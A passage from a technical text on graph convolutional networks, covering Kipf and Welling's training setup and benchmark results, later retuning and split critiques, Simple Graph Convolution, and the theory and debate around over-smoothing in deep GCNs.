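Y_ic is 1 if node i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise, so each labelled node adds minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to its true class to the loss. If node 3 in the example is labelled class 1 and the other two nodes are unlabelled, the loss is −ln 0.583, or about 0.54. With W₀ fixed, one gradient step of size 1 changes W₁ from (1, −1) to about (1.07, −1.07). The probability of class 1 rises from 0.583 to 0.588 at node 3. It also rises at node 1, from 0.697 to 0.709, because all nodes share the same weights. The increase is larger at node 1 because its hidden signal is larger.

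Unlabelled nodes also affect training through their features. The loss at a labelled paper depends on the words of every paper within two citations of it, and the gradient adjusts the weights on those words. The words of a paper more than two citations from every labelled paper do not affect the gradient.

Kipf and Welling trained on the full graph at every step, which is practical because Â is sparse. Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,278 distinct edges, so only 2 × 5,278 + 2,708 = 13,264 of Â's 7.3 million entries are nonzero, and software can skip the rest. For a neural network of fixed size, the computation in a forward pass grows in proportion to the number of edges, as does the memory needed to store A. When data do not fit in a processor's memory, the usual remedy is to train on small batches, but this is awkward here because an exact calculation for one node needs its entire two-step neighbourhood.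 Kipf and Welling left batch training to later work and suggested slower training on an ordinary processor for graphs too large for a graphics card.

Kipf and Welling regularise the 23,040 weights in several ways. Dropout sets a random half of each layer's inputs to zero at every training step. An L2 penalty of 0.0005 discourages large weights in the first layer, which holds 99.5% of them. The optimiser Adam runs for at most 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, and training stops early if the loss on the validation nodes has not fallen for 10 steps in a row. Shchur and colleagues instead describe training as stopping when the validation loss exceeds its own average over the last 10 steps. Reimplementations of the GCN can therefore differ slightly even when every listed setting agrees.

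### The original results

The experiments on the citation networks used the fixed split from Yang and colleagues, with 500 validation and 1,000 test papers. Kipf and Welling chose the dropout rate, the L2 penalty and the number of hidden values on Cora alone and reused them on Citeseer and Pubmed, so the results on those two datasets are less likely to reflect tuning. They did not use the validation labels to compute gradients, but they did use them to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. Cora had 500 validation labels and 140 training labels, so someone with only the training labels could not have tuned the model this way.

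The fourth dataset was NELL, the knowledge graph with 210 classes. Its training set had one labelled example per class. Kipf and Welling used separate settings for NELL, with 64 hidden values. With 61,278 input features, the model therefore has about 3.9 million weights.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | NELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, fixed split | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 66.0 |
| GCN, 10 random splits | 80.1 | 67.9 | 78.9 | 58.4 |
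| Planetoid, best variant | 75.7 | 64.7 | 77.2 | 61.9 |
| Iterative classification | 75.1 | 69.1 | 73.9 | 23.1 |
| Label propagation | 68.0 | 45.3 | 63.0 | 26.5 |
| DeepWalk | 67.2 | 43.2 | 65.3 | 58.1 |

The figures are percentages of test nodes classified correctly. Those for the GCN on the fixed split are means over 100 runs with different random starting weights. Planetoid, Yang and colleagues' earlier method, learns a position for each node from its surroundings in the graph and from the labels. The GCN beat it by 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points, even though Kipf and Welling used the best Planetoid variant for each dataset. The GCN trained faster than Planetoid on Cora (4 seconds against 13) but more slowly on Pubmed (38 seconds against 25).

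On Citeseer, the strongest competitor was iterative classification rather than Planetoid, and it came within 1.2 points of the GCN. This method first labels papers from their words and then relabels them in 10 rounds, using the current labels of their neighbours as extra features. The method did very badly on NELL, possibly because a classifier trained on one example per class assigns poor initial labels and the later rounds build on those errors.

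### How much comes from the graph and how much from the trick

Kipf and Welling then replaced the propagation rule in both layers with the alternatives from their derivation. They also tried removing propagation, which leaves an ordinary neural network that uses only the words.

| Rule | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalisation trick (the GCN) | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| One parameter, without the trick | 79.2 | 69.3 | 77.4 |
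| Two parameters | 80.0 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Neighbours only, no self-term | 80.5 | 68.7 | 77.8 |
| Chebyshev polynomials, K = 2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| Chebyshev polynomials, K = 3 | 79.5 | 69.8 | 74.4 |
| No graph | 55.1 | 46.5 | 71.4 |

On Cora, the GCN is 26.4 points more accurate than the network without a graph. The single-parameter rule accounts for 24.1 of those points, and the renormalisation trick adds the other 2.3, or 23 of the 1,000 test papers. The trick adds 1.0 of the 23.8 points gained on Citeseer and 1.6 of the 7.6 on Pubmed. On Cora and Citeseer, any rule that uses the edges gets most of the benefit. Kipf and Welling tested the alternatives only on the fixed split.

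These gaps overstate what the graph contributes, because the network without a graph is a weak baseline. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026) trained linear classifiers on the same public splits, using the validation set to choose the preprocessing and penalty. From the words alone, they reached 60.2% on Cora, 62.4% on Citeseer and 72.9% on Pubmed. The GCN beats these scores by 21.3 points on Cora, 7.9 on Citeseer and 6.1 on Pubmed. The Citeseer gap is a third of the one in the original comparison. Shchur and colleagues also found that a words-only classifier could reach about 60% on Citeseer, using different splits. The renormalization trick accounts for roughly an eighth of the smaller gap on Citeseer and a quarter of that on Pubmed.

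Copetti and colleagues also measured how much the graph helps an untrained GCN. They trained a linear classifier on top of a GCN with random weights and 256 hidden values. On Cora it scored 73.2%, 13 points more than a classifier using only the words. This gives some numerical support to Kipf and Welling's remark that an untrained GCN extracts useful features. On Citeseer it scored 59.1%, less than the words-only classifier, so the gain is not reliable.

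The neighbours-only rule gives a paper's own words no weight within a single layer, yet on Cora it beats both rules that include them without the renormalisation trick. It works because the classifier has two layers. A paper's words travel to its neighbours in the first layer and come back in the second, so they still contribute to its prediction without a self-loop. On the three-node path, for example, half of node 1's feature returns to node 1.

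More flexible filters did not improve accuracy. A Chebyshev filter with K = 2 needs three weight matrices per layer, for a total of 69,120 weights on Cora, and one with K = 3 needs four per layer. The K = 2 version came within 0.3 points of the GCN on Cora, but both versions fell about 5 points short on Pubmed, which has only 60 training labels. This fits Kipf and Welling's argument for removing parameters to limit overfitting, although the filters' longer reach over two layers, up to four steps with K = 2 and six with K = 3, may also have lowered accuracy.

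### How many layers

Kipf and Welling separately tested models with 1 to 10 layers and found that two or three gave the best accuracy on all three citation networks. Beyond seven layers, training became difficult. They attributed this to each prediction drawing on a larger neighbourhood and to the model having more weights. Later researchers added that repeatedly mixing neighbours' features makes nodes hard to tell apart.

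They also tried a remedy from image recognition, the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output:

H′ = σ(ÂHW) + H

Residual connections made the deeper networks easier to train, but two or three layers remained best. The experiment split all the labelled nodes into five parts and trained on four of them, so a model for Cora had more than 2,000 labels instead of the 140 in the main tests. Training ran for 400 steps with no early stopping. The result is good evidence that using more than three layers does not help on these citation networks, but it does not directly show how many layers are best with 20 labels per class.

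### Objections to the fixed split

Most of the reported scores depend on one choice of 140, 120 or 60 training papers. Kipf and Welling checked this by drawing 10 random splits of the same size. Accuracy fell to 80.1% on Cora and 67.9% on Citeseer and hardly changed on Pubmed. On NELL it fell by 7.6 points to 58.4%, below Planetoid's 61.9% on the fixed split. Since they ran only the GCN on the random splits, how it compares with the other methods on them is unknown.

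Shchur and colleagues ran that kind of comparison for newer models, including the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and MoNet, which learns the shape of its filter. On the standard split of Cora, GAT scored 82.8%, MoNet 82.2% and the GCN 81.9%. On a second split of the same size, the GCN led with 79.0%, and the other two scored 77.9%. Changing the split had a far larger effect on Pubmed, where the GCN dropped from 79.0% to 69.5%. On each split of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the three models were within 2.0 points of each other.

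The three models averaged 81.8%, 81.5% and 81.3% over 100 splits of Cora, each with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so these results don't support ranking them. The GCN's average matches the original 81.5%, but this doesn't show that the fixed split was typical, because Shchur and colleagues used only the largest connected component, which probably made the task easier.

Shchur and colleagues' second objection was about training. The published GAT code allowed up to 100,000 training steps and stopped early only after 100 steps without an improvement, MoNet trained for as many as 3,000 steps, and the GCN stopped at 200. A newer model's better score could therefore come from its training and not from its design. Shchur and colleagues used one training procedure for all models and tuned them equally carefully. On each split, they divided a model's accuracy by that of the best model, and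 the GCN averaged 99.4% over eight datasets, the highest of any model. The GCN was consistently close to the best model, while GAT occasionally failed, with very low scores in 138 of its 2,000 runs on a network of Amazon products.

Part of the variation between splits comes from which nodes are in the test set. Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, found that the same model's accuracy varies significantly with the average homophily of a randomly drawn test set. Homophily explained between 2% and 29% of the variance, depending on the dataset and model. They proposed splitting the nodes so that every part has a similar distribution of both homophily and classes. Across 15 datasets and seven models, this gave more stable accuracy than random splitting on most datasets, while balancing the classes alone helped on only some.

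Better splitting makes a comparison fairer, but it does not make published results comparable. Jami and colleagues list several common protocols, which range from training on 20 labels per class to training on half or more of all nodes. The same GCN can look weak or strong depending on the protocol.

### Retuning the GCN

For several years, papers on new architectures compared them with a GCN that scored close to its original figures. The strongest new models were graph transformers, in which a node can attend to any other node, not only its neighbours. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, gave three older networks, the GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, the same search over settings that a leading graph transformer had received, and retrained the transformers under the same conditions. On 17 of the 18 datasets, the best model was one of the three older networks, and on 10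 of those it was the GCN.

Many of these wins are narrow. On Cora, the retuned GCN scored 85.1% and the best transformer 84.8%, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.9 points over five runs. The results are stronger evidence that the GCN matches graph transformers than that it outperforms them. They do show that the advantage earlier papers reported for transformers came largely from weak baselines.

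The title speaks of classic networks, and the abstract of "slight hyperparameter tuning", but on many datasets the retuned model is no longer the GCN that Kipf and Welling described. Luo and colleagues allowed four main changes:

- Normalisation rescales the hidden values in each layer before the ReLU. The original GCN normalises only the adjacency matrix and the input features.
- Residual connections pass a node's previous values through a second trained matrix W_r and add the result, so a layer computes σ(ÂHW + HW_r).
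- Dropout was already part of the original recipe, but its rate now varies from 0.2 to 0.7 by dataset.
- The number of layers ranges from 1 to 10, and up to 20 on graphs with low homophily.

The hidden layers are also wider, with 64, 256 or 512 values instead of 16, and training can run for 2,500 steps. Luo and colleagues removed one component at a time from the retuned GCN, and the table shows the results. A dash means the best version did not use that component.

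| Dataset | GCN as reported earlier | Retuned | Without normalisation | Without dropout | Without residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6 | 85.1 | – | 83.5 | – |
| Citeseer | 71.6 | 73.1 | – | 71.4 | – |
| Pubmed | 78.8 | 81.1 | – | 80.1 | – |
| Amazon-Ratings | 48.7 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 51.4 | 51.1 |
| Roman-Empire | 73.7 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 85.1 | 74.8 |
| Minesweeper | 89.8 | 97.9 | 96.9 | 94.3 | 86.5 |
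| Pokec | 75.5 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 79.6 |

On the three citation networks, the retuned model uses the same type of layer and the same data split as the original, and it has no normalisation or residual connections. Its gains of 1.5 to 3.5 points come from changes to the width, dropout, learning rate and number of layers, longer training, and a separate search for each dataset. Without dropout, it still scores 1.9 points above the earlier figure on Cora, but slightly below it on Citeseer.

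The 85.1% warrants some caution because the search used the same 500 validation papers and 1,000 test papers as hundreds of earlier studies. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026), in *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, obtained 84.4% on Cora, 72.7% on Citeseer and 80.0% on Pubmed when they reran tuned GCNs. They saw a large gap between the GCN's validation and test accuracy on Cora, but not on any of their 13 other datasets. The retuned GCN is probably better than the original on Cora, but its exact score depends partly on this one split.

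A follow-up, *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks* (Luo, Shi and Wu, 2025), moved from labelling nodes to other tasks, mostly predictions about whole graphs such as molecules. It added three further components: features for edges, a small neural network after each layer, and extra inputs that describe a node's position in the graph. The enhanced GCN cut the mean error on ZINC, a set of 12,000 molecules, from 0.367 to 0.076. On each of 14 datasets, at least one of three enhanced older networks ranked in the top three, and one of them came first on eight. The GCN did less well on COCO-SP, a dataset of images converted to graphs, where its score doubled from 0.13 to 0.27 but the best competing model scored 0.40.

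One of the improvements only brought the GCN up to the level of a very simple method. On PATTERN, where a network has to find a small graph planted inside a larger one, the enhancements raised the GCN's score from 71.9% to 87.0%. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory*, found that logistic regression on simple statistics of a node's two-step neighbourhood reaches 86.6%. A node's degree and the size of the graph alone give 85.2%. The benchmark also uses the same 100 planted graphs for training and testing, so a program that only looks them up scores 96.6%.

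### Graphs with low homophily

The largest gain from retuning, 17.6 points, came on Roman-Empire. Its nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, and its edges join words that follow one another or are grammatically linked. Jami and colleagues found that on average only 5% of a word's neighbours share its label, compared with 83% for a paper in Cora. The retuned GCN beat five networks designed for low homophily on every such dataset that Luo and colleagues tried, so they concluded that these graphs do not require specialised models.

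The ablation suggests that the retuned GCN's gain on Roman-Empire depends on residual connections. Without them, it falls back to 74.8%, roughly where it started. These connections may matter because they make a nine-layer network trainable, or because W_r lets the network treat a node's own features differently from those of its neighbours. The results for GraphSAGE favour the second explanation. GraphSAGE already has separate matrices for a node and its neighbours, and its retuned version reached 91.1% with nine layers and no residual connections.

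W_r, seen as a filter, undoes the step in the derivation that tied a node's weight to that of its neighbours. Training can again set the two weights independently, so the layer can respond to differences between neighbours. On Cora, the two-parameter rule without the trick was 1.5 points less accurate than the GCN, and the best configuration Luo and colleagues found also had no residual connections. On Roman-Empire, setting the weights independently raises accuracy by 16 points.

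A test of linear classifiers by Copetti and colleagues also supports this. On Roman-Empire, a linear classifier scored 64.5% with the raw features but only 44.8% after two rounds of mixing with Â, so propagation destroyed information that the classifier needed. It reached 76.0% when it received the raw, once-mixed and twice-mixed features side by side and could weight each separately. The retuned GCN's success on this graph is therefore poor evidence that the original GCN works well on graphs with low homophily.

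Two other datasets often cited in this debate, Chameleon and Squirrel, contain Wikipedia pages. Their original versions included duplicate nodes that appeared in both the training and test data, which inflated the results. On the corrected versions, Luo and colleagues' GCN scored 46.3% on Chameleon and 45.0% on Squirrel, ahead of every transformer they tested. The corrected Chameleon has only 890 nodes, and the standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs is larger than most of the differences between models.

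### Where the baselines stand in 2026

By 2026 the retuned GCN had become the baseline, and simpler methods were matching it. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz computed fixed summaries of each node's neighbourhood, such as the mean and maximum of its neighbours' features, and trained an ordinary neural network on them. In their assessment, this matched or beat the tuned graph networks on 12 of 14 datasets. The exceptions were Roman-Empire and Minesweeper, a grid of cells in which the task is to find the mines. On Roman-Empire their best variant reached 80.3%, against 91.1% for the GCN. Trained propagation clearly helps on these two datasets, which are also the ones where the tuned GCN depends most on its residual connections.

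The tuned GCN is no longer near the top on Minesweeper, where a model's score is the probability that it ranks a random cell with a mine above a random cell without one. Luo and colleagues reported 97.9% for the GCN. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi give the best published result as 99.55%, and they obtained 99.86% without training a network, by sampling mine positions consistent with the visible numbers.

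Models pretrained on other data pose a more general challenge. In *GraphPFN*, Eremeev, Platonov and colleagues (2025) took a model for ordinary data tables, added attention between neighbouring nodes and trained it on 1.6 million artificial graphs. After further training on each of 13 datasets, GraphPFN beat a carefully tuned GCN on all of them. That GCN had residual connections, normalisation and extra neural-network blocks. With 10% of the nodes for training, GraphPFN scored 90.5% on Pubmed against the GCN's 85.5%, and 46.3% on Amazon-Ratings against 41.4%. Amazon-Ratings has low homophily, so the advantage extends to graphs where neighbouring nodes often have different labels. The GCN scored 53.8% on Amazon-Ratings in Luo and colleagues' study, which used different splits.

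The comparison left out datasets with more than 10 classes, including Roman-Empire, which has 18. *Can TabPFN Compete with GNNs for Node Classification via Graph Tabularization?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method, which adds columns of information about the graph to a data table and uses a model built for such tables. It reports 49.1% on Chameleon and 46.7% on Squirrel, against 46.3% and 45.0% for Luo and colleagues' GCN. The difference is smaller than the standard deviations on Chameleon and about equal to them on Squirrel.

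Enhancing the GCN still improves its results on some tasks. *Rethinking Multi-Label Node Classification* (2026) compares a basic and an enhanced GCN on five graphs whose nodes can have several labels at once. The enhanced version scored higher on all three measures for three of the graphs. On one of these, Delve, one measure rose from 56.8 to 84.2. The enhancements made little difference on the other two graphs, BlogCatalog and PCG.

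## Removing the nonlinearity: Simple Graph Convolution and the limits of depth

The ReLU between its two layers lets a GCN compute more than a weighted sum of its inputs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that most of the accuracy comes instead from mixing neighbours' features. They removed the ReLU and merged the two weight matrices:

softmax(Â(ÂXW₀)W₁) = softmax(Â²XW), where W = W₀W₁.

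On Cora, W has 1,433 × 7 = 10,031 entries, less than half as many as the GCN's two weight matrices combined. Merging W₀ and W₁ into W doesn't change which functions the linear model can represent, because with 16 hidden values and seven classes the product W₀W₁ can equal any matrix of that size. Applying the same steps to K layers gives softmax(Â^K XW), which Wu and colleagues call Simple Graph Convolution (SGC). The linearised GCN is SGC with K = 2.

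Since Â^K X contains no trainable weights, a program can compute it once before training starts. Training then only fits a logistic regression to the smoothed word features. Its loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and SGC's accuracy barely varies between runs.

In the earlier three-node example, the linear model gives the same probabilities as the GCN because no hidden value is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. If W₀ is −1 instead of 1, the ReLU sets every hidden value to zero, and the GCN gives both classes a probability of 0.5 at every node. The linear model still separates the classes, but the signs of its scores are reversed.

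### Accuracy and speed

Wu and colleagues compared the models on the standard split of the citation networks and on 10 random training sets. The table gives the percentage of test papers classified correctly and the training time in seconds, which for SGC includes computing Â^K X.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, standard split | 81.4 | 70.9 | 79.0 |
| SGC, standard split | 81.0 | 71.9 | 78.9 |
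| GCN, random training sets | 80.5 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| SGC, random training sets | 80.6 | 71.4 | 77.0 |
| GCN, training time | 0.49 | 0.59 | 8.31 |
| SGC, training time | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The ReLU therefore adds almost nothing on these datasets, which is also why attackers can use the linearised GCN as a surrogate for the full model. Wu and colleagues suggest that SGC leads on Citeseer because it has fewer weights and so overfits less. Tuning may also have contributed, since they searched for the best L2 penalty for SGC on each dataset but ran the GCN from its released code.

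On Cora, SGC led the GCN by 63.7% to 60.7% with five labels per class. The GCN, which as a nonlinear model might be expected to pull ahead with more labels, overtook SGC only at 80 labels per class, by 90.4% to 90.1%.

The reduction in computation matters most on large graphs. On a graph from the discussion site Reddit with 233,000 nodes and 11.6 million edges, the GCN ran out of memory, while SGC trained in 2.7 seconds and scored 94.9%. FastGCN, which trains a GCN on samples of the graph, took 270 seconds and scored 93.7%. The best model in the comparison, an attention network called GaAN, scored 96.4%.

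SGC also successfully replaced GCN layers in text classification, locating social media users and extracting relations from sentences. For recognising images of unseen categories, however, Wu and colleagues had to put an ordinary six-layer neural network before the propagation steps. The evidence therefore covers only the removal of a ReLU between two multiplications by Â, and other nonlinear processing may still be necessary.

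SGC did badly on whole graphs. Its accuracy was 71.0% on NCI1, a set of molecules, and 76.2% on COLLAB, a set of research collaborations. Both scores were far below those of the Graph Isomorphism Network, which adds up neighbours' features and passes the sum through a small neural network. The GCN version did no better than SGC, so the weakness probably lies in the propagation rule rather than the missing ReLU. On QM8, another molecular dataset, SGC's mean error was 0.03, three times that of two networks with more flexible spectral filters.

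### How self-loops shrink the range of frequencies

Because SGC is linear, its behaviour follows entirely from the eigenvalues of a Laplacian. Wu and colleagues proved that adding a self-loop of weight γ > 0 to every node makes the largest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian strictly smaller and leaves the smallest at 0. The result holds for any undirected graph, weighted or unweighted, that has no isolated nodes.

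The proof bounds the new largest eigenvalue by

1 − γ/(γ + d) − βd/(γ + d),

where d is the highest degree in the graph and β is the smallest eigenvalue of D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2). That matrix has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero, and since one of them is 1, β must be negative. The bound is therefore below 1 − β, the largest eigenvalue without self-loops.

The theorem guarantees a decrease but gives little information about its size. For the three-node path with γ = 1, the bound is 4/3 and the true value is 7/6. For the graph with 99 nodes around a hub, the bound is 1.98 and the true value is 1.49.

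K multiplications scale the component at eigenvalue λ by (1 − λ)^K. Without self-loops, Cora's largest eigenvalue is 2, where this factor is (−1)^K. The highest-frequency component, which changes most sharply between neighbours, therefore flips sign at every step without shrinking. Self-loops lower the largest eigenvalue to about 1.5, so the highest-frequency component still flips sign but roughly halves in size at every step and soon becomes negligible.

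Wu and colleagues compared accuracy with and without self-loops for K from 2 to 10. Accuracy was higher and steadier with self-loops across all values of K. Without them, it dropped markedly whenever K was odd, probably because nodes can lose their own features after an odd number of steps. On the path without self-loops, for example, a signal that starts at node 1 is entirely at node 2 after one step or three.

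Accuracy also fell as K increased for the tied matrix I + D^(-1/2)AD^(-1/2). Wu and colleagues attribute this to the matrix's large response to low frequencies. They did not test half that matrix, which would have shown whether the growth of this response with K was the problem.

### When smoothing helps and when it harms

Low-pass filtering makes connected nodes more alike. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, identified this with Laplacian smoothing, which moves each point towards the average of its neighbours:

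y_i = (1 − γ)x_i + γ Σ_j ã_ij x_j/d̃_i

Here γ sets the smoothing strength, and ã_ij and d̃_i are the entries and row sums of A + I. Setting γ = 1 gives the row-normalised matrix, and using symmetric normalisation instead gives Â.

Li, Han and Wu tested the effect of smoothing on Cora with 20 labels per class. A one-layer network without the graph reached 53.1% accuracy, and one multiplication by Â raised this to 70.8%. A second layer added 2.8 points without the graph and 9.0 points with it. They concluded that smoothing makes the features of papers in the same cluster more similar, so the papers are easier to classify.

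NT and Maehara (2019), in *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks*, described the benefit as noise removal, arguing that the features of the benchmark datasets are already informative and the graph only reduces the noise in them. If a paper and its four neighbours share a topic and their words deviate from it independently, averaging the five divides the variance of the noise by five. If the four neighbours are on a different topic, four-fifths of the average comes from the wrong topic.

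If node 2 of the three-node path belongs to one class and nodes 1 and 3 to the other, most of the useful signal lies in the component that changes sign across both edges. Multiplying by Â twice reduces that component to 1/36 of its size. This matches the earlier result on Roman-Empire, where two rounds of mixing made a linear classifier much less accurate.

Low homophily does not always make mixing harmful, though. In *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) construct a graph in which every edge joins different classes and all nodes have the same features. Because the classes differ in degree, a single layer that sums over neighbours classifies every node correctly. In their opposite example, most neighbours share a class, but a network with only a few layers cannot solve the task because a node's class depends on whether it lies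 more than five steps from a chosen node.

### Over-smoothing

Repeated smoothing eventually removes differences between classes as well as noise. Li, Han and Wu called this over-smoothing. On the path, it shows up when two features start at opposite ends:

| Multiplications by Â | Feature starting at node 1 | Feature starting at node 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.41, 0 | 0, 0.41, 0.50 |
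| 2 | 0.42, 0.34, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.34, 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.29, 0.35, 0.29 | 0.29, 0.35, 0.29 |

Both features approach a multiple of (√2, √3, √2), where each entry is the square root of one plus the node's degree. Any other starting feature does the same, so in the limit the values of two nodes can differ only if the nodes have different degrees or belong to different components.

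Some information survives after finitely many steps. Subtracting the second feature from the first after K steps leaves a signal of 1/2^K at node 1 and −1/2^K at node 3. After ten steps, its magnitude is about 0.001, which a classifier can still use if its weights are large enough, although an L2 penalty discourages large weights.

Li, Han and Wu proved that repeated Laplacian smoothing converges on any graph without a bipartite component, a condition that self-loops always ensure. They correctly describe the limit under symmetric normalisation in their text as proportional to the square root of the degree, but their formula gives it as D^(-1/2). The proof covers only smoothing, without weights or ReLU.

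They also passed the karate club network through untrained GCNs with one to five layers. In the resulting plots, the two classes were fairly well separated after two layers and mixed together after three or more. Kipf and Welling had considered the layout of the same club from an untrained three-layer network good, so these plots are weak evidence about the best depth.

Li, Han and Wu also considered shallow networks an incomplete solution, because two layers cannot carry label information across the graph when very few nodes are labelled. They found that a GCN's accuracy then falls faster than that of label propagation.

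Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, extended the convergence result to networks with weights and ReLUs. Let d(H) be the distance from the features H to the nearest matrix whose columns, within each component, are multiples of √(d_i + 1). After l layers,

d(H_l) ≤ (sρ)^l d(H_0),

where s is the largest singular value of any weight matrix, and ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of Â other than 1. The proof takes each operation in turn. Multiplying by Â shrinks the distance at least by the factor ρ, and the weights increase it at most by the factor s. The ReLU never increases it, because √(d_i + 1) is never negative.

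If sρ is below 1, the distance falls exponentially. On the path, ρ is 1/2, so this happens whenever s is below 2. For s below 1, the theorem is uninteresting because all features shrink to zero. If sρ is 1 or more, the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

On Cora, 1/ρ is about 1.0036, so the theorem is informative only for s between 1 and that value. The slowest-decaying component needs about 190 multiplications by Â to halve. Oono and Suzuki acknowledged that citation networks are too sparse for a useful test and added random edges to Cora, which raised the threshold to 1.11. On this altered graph, networks with s above the threshold were more accurate in almost all configurations. This result supports the theorem on dense graphs but does not explain why GCNs fail on the original Cora after a few layers.

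### The dispute over why deep GCNs fail

Deep GCNs clearly fail. In *Position*, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) tuned and trained networks with 2 to 64 layers, including GCNII, which was designed to prevent over-smoothing and introduced in *Simple and Deep Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020). Each GCNII layer adds back part of the initial features and mixes its weight matrix with the identity. The table gives accuracy in percent.

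| Layers | Cora, GCN | Cora, GCNII | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GCNII | Roman-Empire, GCN | Roman-Empire, GCNII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 87.7 | 88.3 | 41.5 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 74.3 | 75.3 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 27.3 | 65.1 |
| 8 | 36.0 | 75.7 | 83.0 | 88.4 | 18.7 | 61.0 |
| 16 | 31.9 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 88.5 | 16.5 | 60.3 |
| 32 | 31.9 | 67.3 | 63.2 | 88.2 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| 64 | 31.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 88.6 | 14.6 | 58.0 |

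With 16 or more layers, the GCN scores 31.9% on Cora with no variation between runs, which suggests that it assigns every paper to the largest class. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) repeats Kipf and Welling's depth test on Cora and finds that accuracy falls on the training papers as well as the test papers, so overfitting is unlikely to be the cause of the drop.

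*Laplacian-LoRA* (2026) gives the traditional explanation that the shrinking caused by Â comes to dominate learning and makes over-smoothing inevitable. SGC is a useful check on this because it keeps the multiplications by Â and removes everything else between them. With self-loops, its accuracy held up across ten multiplications, whereas the GCN's accuracy on Cora had collapsed by eight layers. At this depth, multiplying by Â does not destroy the information on its own, so the weights, the ReLUs or the training must contribute to the GCN's collapse.

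Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, blamed the weights and ReLUs. They measured how fast differences between nodes disappeared in 128-layer networks, removing one operation at a time. The differences vanished exponentially even without Â, which left an ordinary neural network. They vanished far more slowly without the ReLU. Within a few layers, all the values had shrunk to nearly zero, a familiar problem in deep networks that leaves the early layers with too little gradient. Park and colleagues traced this partly to the usual way of setting a GCN's starting weights, which does not suit ReLUs.

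Two standard remedies, skip connections and batch normalisation, make it possible to train GCNs with up to 1,024 layers without a loss of accuracy. This result does not rule out harm from over-smoothing, since skip connections also preserve differences between nodes.

Another of their experiments gave all nodes identical features, so that the network started out "oversmoothed". Trained GCNs still reached at least 91.3% of their normal accuracy on five datasets. This result is weaker than it looks, because a GCN converges towards features proportional to √(d_i + 1), not identical ones. On the path, one multiplication turns 1, 1, 1 into 0.91, 1.15, 0.91, which is not a multiple of √2, √3, √2. Starting with exact multiples of √(d_i + 1) would be a harder test, because Oono and Suzuki's theorem implies that a GCN without bias terms can only turn them into other multiples of √(d_i + 1).

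Keriven (2025), in *Backward Oversmoothing*, agreed that the failure lies in training but argued that it is specific to graph networks. Training updates the early layers by sending the output errors back through the network, and every layer smooths these errors as well as the features. In a network with row normalisation and no ReLUs, all nodes have the same features after enough layers, so the last layer can only give them all the same output. Training this layer makes the errors over all nodes sum to zero. Smoothing removes everything about the errors except this sum, so the early layers receive almost no gradient while the loss is still high.

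Keriven proved a version of this with nonlinear activations and showed that ordinary networks need not behave this way. The result would explain why the deep GCNs on Cora seem to predict one class for every node, but it assumes row normalisation, so it does not strictly cover Â. *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) links over-smoothing directly to the mechanism behind vanishing gradients, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

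The disagreement is partly about measurement. The usual measure, Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared differences across edges after dividing each node's features by √(d_i + 1). *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) proves that on a connected graph, one multiplication by Â multiplies this energy by at most ρ², which is 1/4 on the path. But the energy also depends on the size of the features. When Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica doubled the weights of a GCN on Cora, the energy exploded with depth instead of collapsing. Doubling all the scores does not change which class scores highest, so the energy can change greatly without affecting accuracy.

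Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, proposed the effective rank instead, roughly the number of independent directions that the nodes' features occupy. They trained separate networks at eight depths from 2 to 24 layers. For GCNs on Cora, accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the effective rank (minus 1) and −0.79 with Dirichlet energy. The energy therefore tended to rise as accuracy fell, the opposite of what over-smoothing should produce.

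They also proved that large weights may not prevent the collapse. In a linear GCN with random weights, the part of the features proportional to √(d_i + 1) eventually becomes much larger than the rest, however large the weights are. On the path with a weight of 3 in each layer, the difference between nodes 1 and 3 grows by half per layer, but the common part triples.

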